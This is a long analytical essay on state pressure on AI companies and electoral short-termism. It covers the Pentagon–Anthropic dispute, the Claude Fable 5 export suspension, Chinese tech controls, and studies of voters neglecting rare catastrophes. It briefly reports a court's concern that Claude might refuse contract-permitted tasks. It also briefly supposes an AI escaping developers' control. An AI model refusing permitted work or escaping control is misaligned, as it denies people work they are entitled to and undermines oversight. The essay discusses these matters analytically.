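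The government maintained that it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of the company's views. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that an appeal to national security should not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

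The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight from the start. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The US was fighting in Iran at the time.

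In September the same court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought only its actions mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

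Under Henderson's reading, an official needs some reason to suspect deception or sabotage, while under the majority's, a supplier can become a security risk by openly refusing to let its product do something the Pentagon wants. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic told the court that the majority's reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every contractor. "Every" may be an exaggeration, since most suppliers have no dispute with the Pentagon. But software companies commonly set conditions on how customers use their products, so many could be vulnerable if a dispute arose.

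Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies are allowed to use Claude.

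Neither side has changed its position. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two Lin recorded as undisputed.

### Whose ends the pressure served

The government argued that its pressure served the public because elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a military that needs a company's permission to act is partly under that company's control. Hegseth had also told the Pentagon to put the same "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so the original demand did not single out Anthropic and, on its own, was a legitimate way to direct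 a supplier.

According to Anthropic, the pressure served the people in office. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei said the Pentagon disliked the company for not supporting Trump, for backing AI regulation and for keeping to its two bans. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. The timing fits Amodei's complaint, but the Pentagon may just have needed a new supplier. Lin's findings are better evidence because they rest on what officials wrote at the time. She found that the officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them.

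The punishment looks like an attempt at co-option. It targeted one company after a public refusal, and the judge who examined the record most closely found that most of it had no lawful basis. The appeals court's ruling weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao rejected the retaliation claim in their own case but said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in hers, according to ETV Bharat.

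The attempt also failed in its immediate aim, since Anthropic never accepted the terms. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, so the blacklisting did not cripple the company. This was largely because Lin's injunction stopped the widest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Anthropic had estimated that those measures, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court, and many companies would have accepted the terms.

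The government's conduct showed that it still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around then. This interest is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage, and it gave Anthropic bargaining power that few companies under state pressure would have.

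### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

This time the government was the side that wanted restraint. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about 18 days.

Officials already had reason to worry that Anthropic's models could be misused. In May, according to Freedom Bunker, Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair security flaws. The same ability would help an attacker find flaws to exploit. This makes it plausible that officials had a real fear about safety, though it does not prove that Mythos prompted the action against Fable 5.

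Export controls are poorly suited to acting on such a fear. Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, so they govern who receives a product rather than whether it is safe to release. But they are quick, because the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a rule for the whole industry. Limiting foreign access to an online service with millions of users may also mean shutting it down for everyone, because the company cannot easily tell which users are foreigners.

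The suspension looks more like safety oversight than co-option. It concerned a risk to the public, it was brief, and it brought officials and their party no obvious benefit. If officials had wanted to cripple Anthropic, they could have kept the restriction in place longer. An administration that only wanted the model for itself would have had little need to dispute its safety.

But the government's actions were just as consistent with co-option. It singled out one company, and the matter ended in private bargaining. Anthropic was also suing the administration over the blacklisting, and a judge had already found that officials had probably retaliated against it, so the company had reason to wonder whether a concession in one dispute would help it in the other. The best evidence about motive would be how officials treated a rival's model with similar abilities. If they ignored it, the case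 for co-option would be much stronger.

Courts could have done little about a restriction this short. Judge Lin acted fast in March and still took 17 days to block the blacklisting, so an equally fast ruling on Fable 5 would have come just as the suspension was ending.

### Public shareholdings

Most discussion of public ownership of AI companies has been about proposals. The US government has bought a large stake in a chipmaker, but stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are still ideas at different stages.

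| Company | Stake | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | About 10% | Done: the government agreed in August 2025 to buy it for $8.9 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No fixed size | Floated: Trump said the government might take shares, amid reports of talks |
| OpenAI | 5% | Floated: the company is said to have discussed it |
| AI companies in general | 50% | Floated: Senator Bernie Sanders proposed transferring the shares to a public fund |

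The Intel stake may not be representative of the other cases. Intel had been struggling for years and was waiting for government grants, so it had reasons to accept a deal that gave the government shares in exchange for them. The government's formal power is also limited because it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

A stake in a leading AI company would cost far more. At Anthropic's November valuation of nearly $2 trillion, 5% would be worth almost $100 billion, about 11 times the price of the Intel stake. Leftover grants could not cover that sum, so Congress would have to provide the money or the company would have to hand over shares for little or nothing. A company might do so to share its gains with the public or in exchange for protection, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

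Sanders's plan would take much more from the companies, but Congress would have to pass it, so the decision would be public and the rules would cover a whole industry. The companies would probably sue, since the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the plan survived, the danger of co-option would depend on who voted the fund's shares. If the president could choose and dismiss the fund's trustees at will, he would control half the votes in every leading AI company.

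Technology executives have taken the prospect of state control seriously. In June, Alex Karp warned that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum. He knows the Pentagon well, because his company, Palantir, sells to it and supplied Claude to defence agencies from 2024, but his warning is evidence only of what he feared. Hegseth's threats in February concerned how the military could use Anthropic's model, not who owned the company.

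### How China controls its technology companies

The same means can have greater effect in China, where courts and legislatures are too weak to restrain the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which was about to raise about $34 billion. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

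The government said it was curbing monopolies and financial risk, and it had grounds for concern about both. Alibaba had punished merchants for selling on rival platforms, and Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks bore nearly all the losses if borrowers defaulted. But the timing suggests that officials also wanted to show what happened to businessmen who challenged them. The same decision can serve both legitimate regulation and co-option, which is one reason officials' stated aims are weak evidence of their motives.

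The Chinese state also uses small shareholdings. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a "golden share" lets officials see the company's decisions from inside at almost no cost. The Communist Party also has organisations within most large private companies, and a 2017 law requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services.

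For AI, the clearest example is licensing in China. Rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also cover privacy, discrimination and training data quality, which regulators in any country might want to control. But chatbots released in China avoid or refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A single approval process can therefore protect users while also shielding the ruling party from criticism.

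The largest difference from the US is that a Chinese company has little hope of stopping a determined leadership, because the courts answer to the party, which also controls the press. Anthropic sued the US government, kept criticising it and won a ruling that officials had violated its constitutional rights, whereas Alibaba publicly accepted its fine. The main restraint on the Chinese authorities was economic, and they eased the campaign after investors sold Chinese technology shares and growth slowed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

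China is a poor guide to how American oversight of AI would develop, because the party had power over courts, the press and business long before it wrote rules for chatbots. But China does show that a government can exercise a great deal of control through measures that don't look extreme individually, such as a 1% stake, a delayed listing and a licence.

### How far these cases support the argument

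These cases show that states can and do pressure AI companies, including in a democracy. The Pentagon dispute also shows that officials can do harm by announcing measures they have no authority to impose, and that a court can stop some of that harm within weeks.

These cases cannot show how often states pressure AI companies, because they are known for being dramatic. Anthropic's dispute became public because the company refused and went to court. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, but outsiders cannot easily learn whether those suppliers agreed with the Pentagon or were afraid to object. Quiet compliance would make co-option look rarer than it is. Ordinary oversight also attracts little attention, so a list of famous cases leaves out the inspections and tests in which officials did their job and nobody complained.

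The cases also do not show that safety oversight leads to co-option. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic grew out of a purchase, and Hegseth was not responsible for checking whether AI models were safe. Export controls existed long before the argument over Fable 5. All these powers would remain if governments refused to create an AI safety regulator. To find out whether oversight makes abuse more likely, researchers would have to compare many countries and industries, including those where regulators have for decades had the power to block dangerous products.

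## Why elections may lead politicians to neglect rare catastrophes

A government that never abused its power over AI companies could still fail to protect people from a disaster if its leaders lost votes by paying for protection. Economists have studied this kind of electoral short-termism since the 1970s, at first to explain inflation and unemployment. Their models specify what voters and politicians would have to know and want for politicians to neglect the future, but they don't prove that politicians do so.

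### The political business cycle

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published a model in which governments time economic booms to suit elections. Nordhaus (1989) later wrote in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* that the model starts from the premise that voters care about the economy while politicians care about power.

Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, presents a simple version. Output rises above its normal level when inflation is higher than people expected:

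*Y* = *Y*\* + γ(π − πᵉ)

Here *Y* is output, *Y*\* is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and γ is a positive number. People expect inflation to stay where it was in the previous period. Suppose it was 2%. A government that lets it rise to 4% just before an election gets a boom and lower unemployment. Afterwards people expect 4%, so bringing inflation back down to 2% causes a recession. The government does this early in its term, so voters have partly forgotten the recession by the next election.

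The model's weakness is that it assumes voters are fooled by the same manipulation every time. If they anticipated it, they would expect the higher inflation, and the boom would never happen. The early evidence was also mixed. Dubois lists seven studies that supported the theory and seven that didn't. By 1989 Nordhaus himself thought a clear pattern was unlikely, because political institutions vary so much and voters can learn to recognise manipulation.

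### Why even rational voters get too little investment

Later economists showed that elections can cause short-termism without anyone being fooled. In *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* (*The Economic Journal*, 2013), Bonfiglioli and Gancia assume that voters fully understand politicians' incentives but cannot see what politicians do.

In their model, a politician holds office for one period and then faces an election. The country's performance, such as average income, is *y*₁ before the election and *y*₂ after it:

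*y*₁ = ability + effort − *i* + luck

*y*₂ = ability + *f*(*i*) + luck

The politician chooses *i*, the amount to invest in policies that pay off later, and *f*(*i*) is the return. Voters see only *y*₁. They want to keep able politicians, but they can't tell whether a good result came from ability, hard work, luck or skimping on investment. The best they can do is re-elect any politician who performs at least as well as they would expect an average one to.

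Every dollar invested lowers *y*₁ and makes it harder to reach that standard. Society does best if investment continues until the last dollar returns exactly a dollar after discounting, or β*f*′(*i*) = 1, where β is the weight people give to the future. The politician stops earlier, where β*f*′(*i*) = 1 + β*gc*. Here *c* is what staying in office is worth to him, and *g* is how much a dollar of current performance changes his chance of re-election. The extra term, β*gc*, is the value to him of the re-election chances he loses by investing another dollar. For example, with the invented values *f*(*i*) = 2√*i*, β = 1 and *gc* = 0.5, the best level of investment is 1 and the politician chooses 0.44.

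Voters expect a politician to underinvest in prevention and raise their standard accordingly, so his chance of re-election is one half, just as it would be if every politician invested properly. But if he alone invested properly, his chance would fall. For example, if everyone in a town assumes that mayors neglect the storm drains and spend the money on roads, a mayor who quietly repairs the drains will have worse roads than people expect, and they will conclude that she is bad at her job.

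In this model, the bias is smaller when holding office is less rewarding, because the politician has less to lose. It is also smaller when economic results depend more on luck, because his actions then have less effect on voters' verdict. Voters who can see his choices will not mistake investment for incompetence, but if their information contains errors, rational voters ignore it because they think they already know what he will do. Limiting politicians to one term eliminates the bias, but it also removes a reason to work hard and stops voters from keeping good leaders. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that a one-term limit can be worthwhile only when the rewards of office are large and long-term investment matters more than these losses.

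Bonfiglioli and Gancia offer some evidence for the most surprising claim, the one about luck. In 20 wealthy countries between 1975 and 2000, a rise of one percentage point in their measure of economic volatility was followed by a government deficit that was lower by about 0.35% of GDP. This is only a correlation, and it concerns budgets rather than disasters. It also doesn't suggest that doubt about a danger makes politicians prepare for it, because the uncertainty that helps in the model is about how to judge present performance, while the return on investment is known.

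### A programme that nobody sees working

In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, a politician underinvests because the benefits arrive too late. With rare disasters, a politician may have little to gain even from protection that works immediately. For example, suppose a hypothetical disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1,000 billion, and a programme costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

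| | Without the programme | With the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of disaster in a year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss from disaster in a year | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the programme in a year | None | $2 billion |
| Chance of no disaster in a four-year term | 96.1% | 98.0% |

The expected benefit is $5 billion a year, two and a half times the cost, so a government that cared only about the public would run the programme. But over a four-year term, the programme raises the chance of no disaster only from 96.1% (0.99⁴) to 98.0% (0.995⁴). Voters pay $8 billion for certain, and about 49 times out of 50 the outcome is the same as it would have been without the programme.

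Voters therefore learn almost nothing from a term without a disaster about whether their leaders protected them. Suppose a voter can't observe the programme and thinks it equally likely that the president ran it or neglected it. After four years without a disaster, she should raise her estimate that he ran it from 50% to 50.5%. She would learn more from a disaster, which should lower her estimate to about 34%, but if she then blamed the president, there would still be a one in three chance that he had done the right thing.

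The programme improves the average result but makes the usual result slightly worse. A politician who needs to meet a standard on election day cares about the usual result. This is an exception to Bonfiglioli and Gancia's finding that elections don't distort policies whose costs and benefits both arrive before the vote. In their model those benefits are certain, so voters always see them in the results.

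*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, by Fox and Van Weelden, contains the formal model closest to this example. In the model, an official who wants to keep his job can act to prevent a crisis, and the people he serves judge his ability only by what happens. They would want him to act if the crisis could be catastrophic, but if it is rare enough, he puts his effort into other things that benefit them instead.

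The example makes the politician's position look worse than it often is, because voters can see some kinds of protection, such as a flood barrier, and a candidate can promise to build one. The example also assumes that everyone knows the odds. In practice, an opponent could say that the danger is imaginary, and four years without a disaster would seem to support that claim.

### When voters would rather not know

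Voters may avoid information as well as lack it. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) models an election in which climate change may be mild or severe. The two candidates know which it is and care only about winning. Each voter receives some evidence and decides how seriously to take it. Expecting a bad future is unpleasant, so voters have a reason to dismiss bad news.

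Denter's result depends on whether severe climate change would do more harm, even with the right policy, than a strict policy that turns out to be unnecessary. If so, voters are happier believing that climate change is mild, whatever they expect the government to do. They treat every warning as noise, most of them prefer the mild policy, and both candidates offer it even when they know it is wrong.

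If the loss is smaller, trust in government matters. Voters who expect a strict policy prefer to believe that the danger is real, because otherwise their sacrifice would be wasted, while those who expect the government to do nothing prefer to believe that nothing needs doing. Either expectation can prove correct, since candidates follow what voters believe. For AI, this would mean that widespread doubt about the government's ability to regulate could make people less willing to accept that AI poses a serious danger.

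Having candidates who care about the public as well as about winning only partly solves the problem. Denter shows that both candidates may then offer the right policy if the wrong one would do enough harm relative to the value of holding office. But they may also both offer the wrong policy, because a candidate who alone switched to the right one would lose and change nothing.

Denter's main model assumes that people lose nothing by deceiving themselves. That is reasonable for voting, since a single vote almost never decides an election, but less so for someone choosing whether to buy a house on a flood plain. The model also has voters ignore bad news completely, which is too extreme because many people do believe frightening things about the climate. A weaker version, in which fear makes some voters discount warnings, is more plausible and would still reduce politicians' reward for acting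 on them.

### What catastrophic risk adds

The disaster in the worked example hits one country, has known odds and harms people who can vote. The worst catastrophes may have none of these features.

The harm from a pandemic or an AI system that escaped its developers' control would cross borders, so other countries would share the benefit of preventing it. Suppose that only a tenth of the $1,000 billion loss would fall on the country paying for the programme. That country's expected benefit would be $0.5 billion a year, against a cost of $2 billion, so even a government that faced no elections might refuse to pay. Ten such countries could split the cost and each get $0.5 billion of benefit for $0.2 billion, but each would gain more if the other nine paid.

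Countries also have trouble trusting one another to keep their commitments. The political philosopher Simon Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, points out that a government can't bind its successors, so the next president could reverse President Obama's climate orders. Other governments know this and may hesitate to make sacrifices in return for a promise that a new government could break after the next election.

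The odds of an unprecedented disaster can't be worked out from past records. The chance of seeing no disaster in 50 years is 61% if the annual risk is 1%, and 95% if it is 0.1%. Fifty years without a disaster are therefore likely at either level of risk, but the programme is worth $5 billion a year at the higher level and only $0.5 billion at the lower. A politician who refuses to spend $2 billion may be short-sighted or may just believe the lower estimate, and voters have no good way to tell which.

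Finally, many of those who would suffer can't vote because they haven't been born. Caney regards this as perhaps the most fundamental problem. Democracy works well partly because the people a policy affects can report how it is going and remove leaders who harm them, but future people can do neither. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be born afterwards to object. How much weight this deserves is morally disputed, but the case for action doesn't always depend on it. In the worked example, the benefits to people already alive were enough to justify the programme's cost.

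### Harmful short-termism

A government can be right to put the present first, for example by spending on a famine this year instead of on a research programme. Caney therefore uses the term "harmful short-termism" only when a focus on the short term leads a government to violate its responsibilities. It may fail to protect the long-term interests of people already alive, or fail in its duties to those who come later. In his view, governments owe future people a quality of life no lower than the one people claim for themselves today.

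This definition separates neglect from reasonable priorities, but applying it requires first judging what governments owe and how large the danger is. Two people could agree on every fact about a politician's behaviour and still disagree about whether it was harmful short-termism, because one of them thought the risk was negligible.

Caney traces the problem to four causes, only one of which involves elections. First, people are bad at noticing dangers that build up slowly, and abstract projections move them less than suffering they can see. Second, political systems reward benefits that arrive before the next election. Third, no lasting authority can hold later governments to a plan. Fourth, much of the future is unknown. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, illustrated the second cause in 1981. When asked about the long-term funding of Social Security, the American public pension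 system, he reportedly saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010".

Caney's remedies include describing future harms vividly enough for people to feel them. Denter's model suggests this could backfire, because voters have the strongest reason to stop listening when they hear that catastrophe is coming whatever they do. The two views are compatible if the description includes a way to avoid the worst of the harm. In Denter's model, people can face bad news when they trust the government to respond and the loss that would remain after a response is moderate.

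### Replies to the theory

One reply is that parties outlast their leaders. A president may leave office after four years, but a party that expects to govern for 20 of the next 40 years faces an 18% chance that the disaster in the worked example will happen while it is in power, or about 10% with the programme. That difference is large enough to matter to anyone who cares about the party's reputation. Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that parties care only about winning votes. He compares them to defence lawyers, who would be failing if winning were their only aim, since about 90% of criminal cases end in a plea bargain that counts as a loss for the defence. A party that wants particular results will give up some votes to get them. Still, party leaders need to win the next election first, and most parties formed around disputes about taxes, religion or class. Concern for results makes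 a party far-sighted about a catastrophe only if its members care about preventing it.

Voters also care about their children. In a talk on political short-termism, the philosopher Tyler John observed that this concern has a limit, because everyone we will ever meet belongs to a generation now living. A child born in 2026 could easily be alive in 2100, so concern for children is a good reason to prevent any AI catastrophe expected this century, though a poor reason to prepare for an asteroid in the year 3000. But even parents who would gladly pay for their children's safety can't tell, when a term passes without a catastrophe, which politician kept them safe.

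The threat of blame gives politicians a more selfish reason to act. Suppose a disaster would cut a president's chance of re-election from 50% to zero. The programme makes a disaster during his term about two percentage points less likely, so it raises his chance of re-election by about one point. He would do better to cancel it if spending the $8 billion on tax cuts or roads would raise his chance by more than that. Blame is a stronger incentive when the danger is more likely, the remedy is cheaper or a disaster would disgrace a whole party for decades.

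Voters can also blame a government for problems it did not cause. Nordhaus notes that voters in the 1970s responded to inflation caused by oil and food shocks much as they did to inflation that governments had caused. If voters punish whoever is in office when a catastrophe happens, whether or not they prepared for it, politicians benefit from prevention only when it succeeds. The very worst catastrophes would also prevent any later election, so voters could not punish anyone for them.

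It is partly unclear whether real voters behave as these models assume. Healy and Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, while *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it.

The most important reply for AI is that the alternatives to elected politicians have short horizons too. A dictator doesn't have to win votes, but he may fear a coup next month, and he is no better at predicting the future. Caney calls it "a dangerous politics of fantasy" to imagine far-sighted rulers free of ordinary human limits. Company managers have a similar problem to politicians. Bonfiglioli and Gancia cite earlier work by Jeremy Stein on how the same concern for reputation can make listed firms short-sighted. An AI company that spends six months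 on extra safety tests bears the cost at once, and its investors may never know that the tests prevented an accident. Electoral short-termism is therefore a poor argument for leaving oversight to the companies.

It is a better argument for adding bodies that don't face re-election. John recommends assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts and advise on behalf of future generations, as well as government research institutes that publish their findings on long-term risks. Such bodies could supply some of the reliable information that voters lack. But they would only advise, and the politicians they advised would still need to win elections.

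### Three predictions for AI

If the theory is right, politicians should pay most attention to AI harms that voters can already see. A parent knows whether a chatbot has given her son dangerous advice, and a household notices when a data centre pushes up its electricity bill. These voters can also tell before the next election whether a new law has helped, so politicians who want credit have a reason to pass it. Voters would have no such evidence that a law had prevented an AI-assisted biological attack. Tackling visible harms would be reasonable, and politicians who sincerely thought them more serious would also focus on them. The theory would therefore gain more support if politicians who privately thought catastrophe the greater danger still spent their time on chatbots and electricity bills.

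Action against catastrophic risk should also tend to follow incidents. Someone who considers an annual risk of 1% and one of 0.1% equally likely should, after a disaster in a single year, raise the probability of the higher figure to 91%. An incident also makes safety rules easier for politicians to justify, since voters can now picture what the rules are for. Laws passed after an incident tend to address that incident, which may look little like the next one. They also depend on a warning serious enough to change minds but mild enough to survive. Costly rules adopted during a long period without incidents would count against the prediction that action follows incidents.

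The remaining prediction is that politicians will prefer cheap or symbolic measures. A commission, a declaration or a voluntary pledge lets a politician appear concerned without raising taxes or angering an industry. If an effective programme changes the visible outcome only once in 50 terms, voters can't easily distinguish it from an ineffective one. John similarly argues that re-election rewards actions with visible short-term symbolic effects.

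Cheap measures may still be useful, however. A small research institute costs little, and a duty to publish test results might change how a company behaves. A better test than cost is whether a measure gives officials the power to stop or change what a developer does, and whether they use that power when it is expensive. This theory could not easily explain politicians passing such a law before any disaster, despite industry opposition and with no obvious votes to gain.

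## Tests of short-term thinking among voters and politicians

The models of electoral short-termism assume that voters give little credit for protection they cannot see, and American election results fit that assumption. But when researchers describe a policy to people and ask whether they would support it, most are fairly willing to wait for the benefits. Politicians' survey answers are also more far-sighted than the models predict.

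### How Americans vote after disasters

Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in more than 3,000 US counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either kind in the three years before an election. They adjusted for each county's usual leaning, the national swing, storm damage and the party's previous result in the county.

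Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, and nationally about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly negative, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval would give the party only about 0.1 points for the same increase, far less than relief did.

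Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness spending is worth. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Because levees and other defences last longer than one cycle, they put the total benefit of a dollar at about $15, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear.

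That figure is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for one cycle, or $3 to $27 in total. It is also an average over past projects, so if the government tackled the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would prevent less. Even the bottom of the range is well above the cost, yet the government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

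The study's results give little sign that voters are impatient, although its title calls them myopic. Preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spread over three years. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. People who receive a cheque know that the government has helped them, but they may never find out who paid to clear the roads.

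Almost all preparedness spending went to public goods (only 0.4% went to individuals), so the study cannot show whether voters neglect prevention in particular or public goods in general. It also cannot show whether they knew about the spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on later research that attributed opposition to such spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

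### Impatience or doubt

A person might discount a future benefit because she would rather have it now, or because she doubts that it will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tried to separate these two reasons with a survey experiment on Americans in 2008. Respondents read about a reform of Social Security pensions that would impose immediate costs. The researchers randomly varied when the benefits would begin, for example after five years or after 40.

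Support for the reform fell as its benefits moved further into the future. Doubt explained this much better than impatience did. There was little sign that people with characteristics that usually go with impatience reacted more strongly to the delay. Some respondents were unsure that the reform would work as described, and some expected politicians to break the promise or spend the money on something else. Delay also mattered more when the researchers described the benefits only in words than when they gave a dollar figure, perhaps because a vague promise is easier to doubt.

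The clearest evidence is about trust. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), an early version of the research, found that people who trusted the government to use resources wisely showed no detectable discounting, while those with little trust were highly sensitive to delay. These effects were strongest when the researchers encouraged respondents to think about what the reform would cost them personally.

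The survey measured trust that respondents already had, so something else about people who are more trusting might explain their patience. A later infrastructure experiment by Jacobs and Matthews partly addresses this problem. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of 57 studies, reports that people in the experiment were more supportive when a more trusted institution would carry out the policy. They were also more willing to pay higher taxes when the rules made it difficult for politicians to divert the money.

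Politicians can win over voters who doubt that a promised benefit will arrive by making the promise hard to break, but impatient voters will be won over only if the benefit comes sooner. Doubt is likely to be a serious obstacle for AI policy, since most Americans have little confidence in the government to regulate AI. It would matter less for rules whose costs fall mainly on AI companies, because voters would not feel that they were paying in advance for something they might never get.

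### How much delay matters beside other things

In 2019 Christensen and Rapeli ran a conjoint experiment, like Lundgren and Tallberg's on AI rules, with about 830 Finnish adults. Each respondent chose between seven pairs of invented policies, which varied at random in seven features, including subject, cost and when the benefits would arrive. For example, a respondent might choose between an education policy with a small tax rise and benefits within two years, and a health policy with no tax rise and benefits in 20 to 30 years.

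Across about 5,800 choices, policies with benefits in five to ten years were as popular as those with benefits within two years, even though the longer wait would run past the next election. When the benefits took 20 to 30 years, a policy's chance of being chosen fell by 3.7 percentage points. A large tax rise lowered it by about 19 points, so delay mattered much less than cost.

Ogami notes that trust in parliament, politicians and parties made no difference to how respondents reacted to delay. This seems to contradict the American results, but the high-trust group had only 87 respondents, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Ogami also told respondents how likely each policy was to succeed, so delay gave them less reason for doubt than in the Social Security experiment. The 3.7 points may therefore come closer to measuring pure impatience, which would suggest that impatience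 is weak, at least in Finland.

### What politicians choose

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, put a similar question to politicians. They surveyed more than 1,500 elected members of Canadian local governments between 2020 and 2022, many of them more than once, and collected 2,456 answers. They asked the politicians to imagine that a busy bridge in their municipality was in very poor repair and that the council was about to vote on two plans. After the first year, the researchers rewrote the task to make the plan for a new bridge more painful in the short run.

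| | 2020 version | 2021 and 2022 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A: emergency repairs | Four months of night closures and lane reductions | Ten weeks of the same, with minimal effects on congestion |
| What plan A achieves | The bridge lasts another 10 years | The same |
| Plan B: a new bridge | Five years of re-routed traffic, with more congestion and longer commutes | Five years of long detours, serious congestion and frustrated residents |
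| What plan B achieves | A larger bridge that lasts at least 60 years | The same |

A majority chose the new bridge every year. The study's regression results imply that roughly 70% did so in the first version and 60% in the second. The drop of about 12 points also appeared among the 629 politicians who answered both versions, so a change in who took part cannot explain it. But the rewritten task also made the repairs in plan A quicker and less disruptive, and some politicians may have switched for that reason.

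In 2022 the researchers also asked politicians to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether voters focus on the short term or the long term. Of these politicians, 48% said voters leaned towards the short term, 35% said the long term, and 17% chose the midpoint. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge, a larger gap than rewriting the task produced.

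This suggests that politicians neglect the future partly because they expect voters to punish them for attending to it. If the Finnish results apply elsewhere, some politicians are underestimating voters. But the study did not change anyone's beliefs, so politicians' own preferences could instead be shaping what they believe about voters. A councillor who dislikes expensive projects may find it convenient to believe that voters dislike them too. Sheffer and colleagues also suggest that politicians who see voters as far-sighted care less about short-term costs. The evidence for this is weak, because rewriting the task lowered support for the new bridge by 13 points in one group and 8 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

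Having an election soon made no clear difference to politicians' choices. They were slightly more likely to choose the new bridge as an election approached, by about one point a year, but this was not statistically significant. The result counts against the common view that politicians become more short-sighted as the vote gets closer. It is weaker evidence that they ignore elections altogether, because the new bridge would take five years to build, so even a councillor at the start of a term would face the next election with the roads still congested. Canadian local politicians also usually win re-election, so they may feel safe enough to annoy some drivers.

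The task left out much of what makes prevention difficult. Everyone agreed that the bridge was failing, and voters could see the new one being built. The politicians were answering a researcher, with no residents complaining to them, and may have wanted to look responsible. Adding a few sentences about traffic led to a 12-point drop, which suggests that real traffic would have a larger effect.

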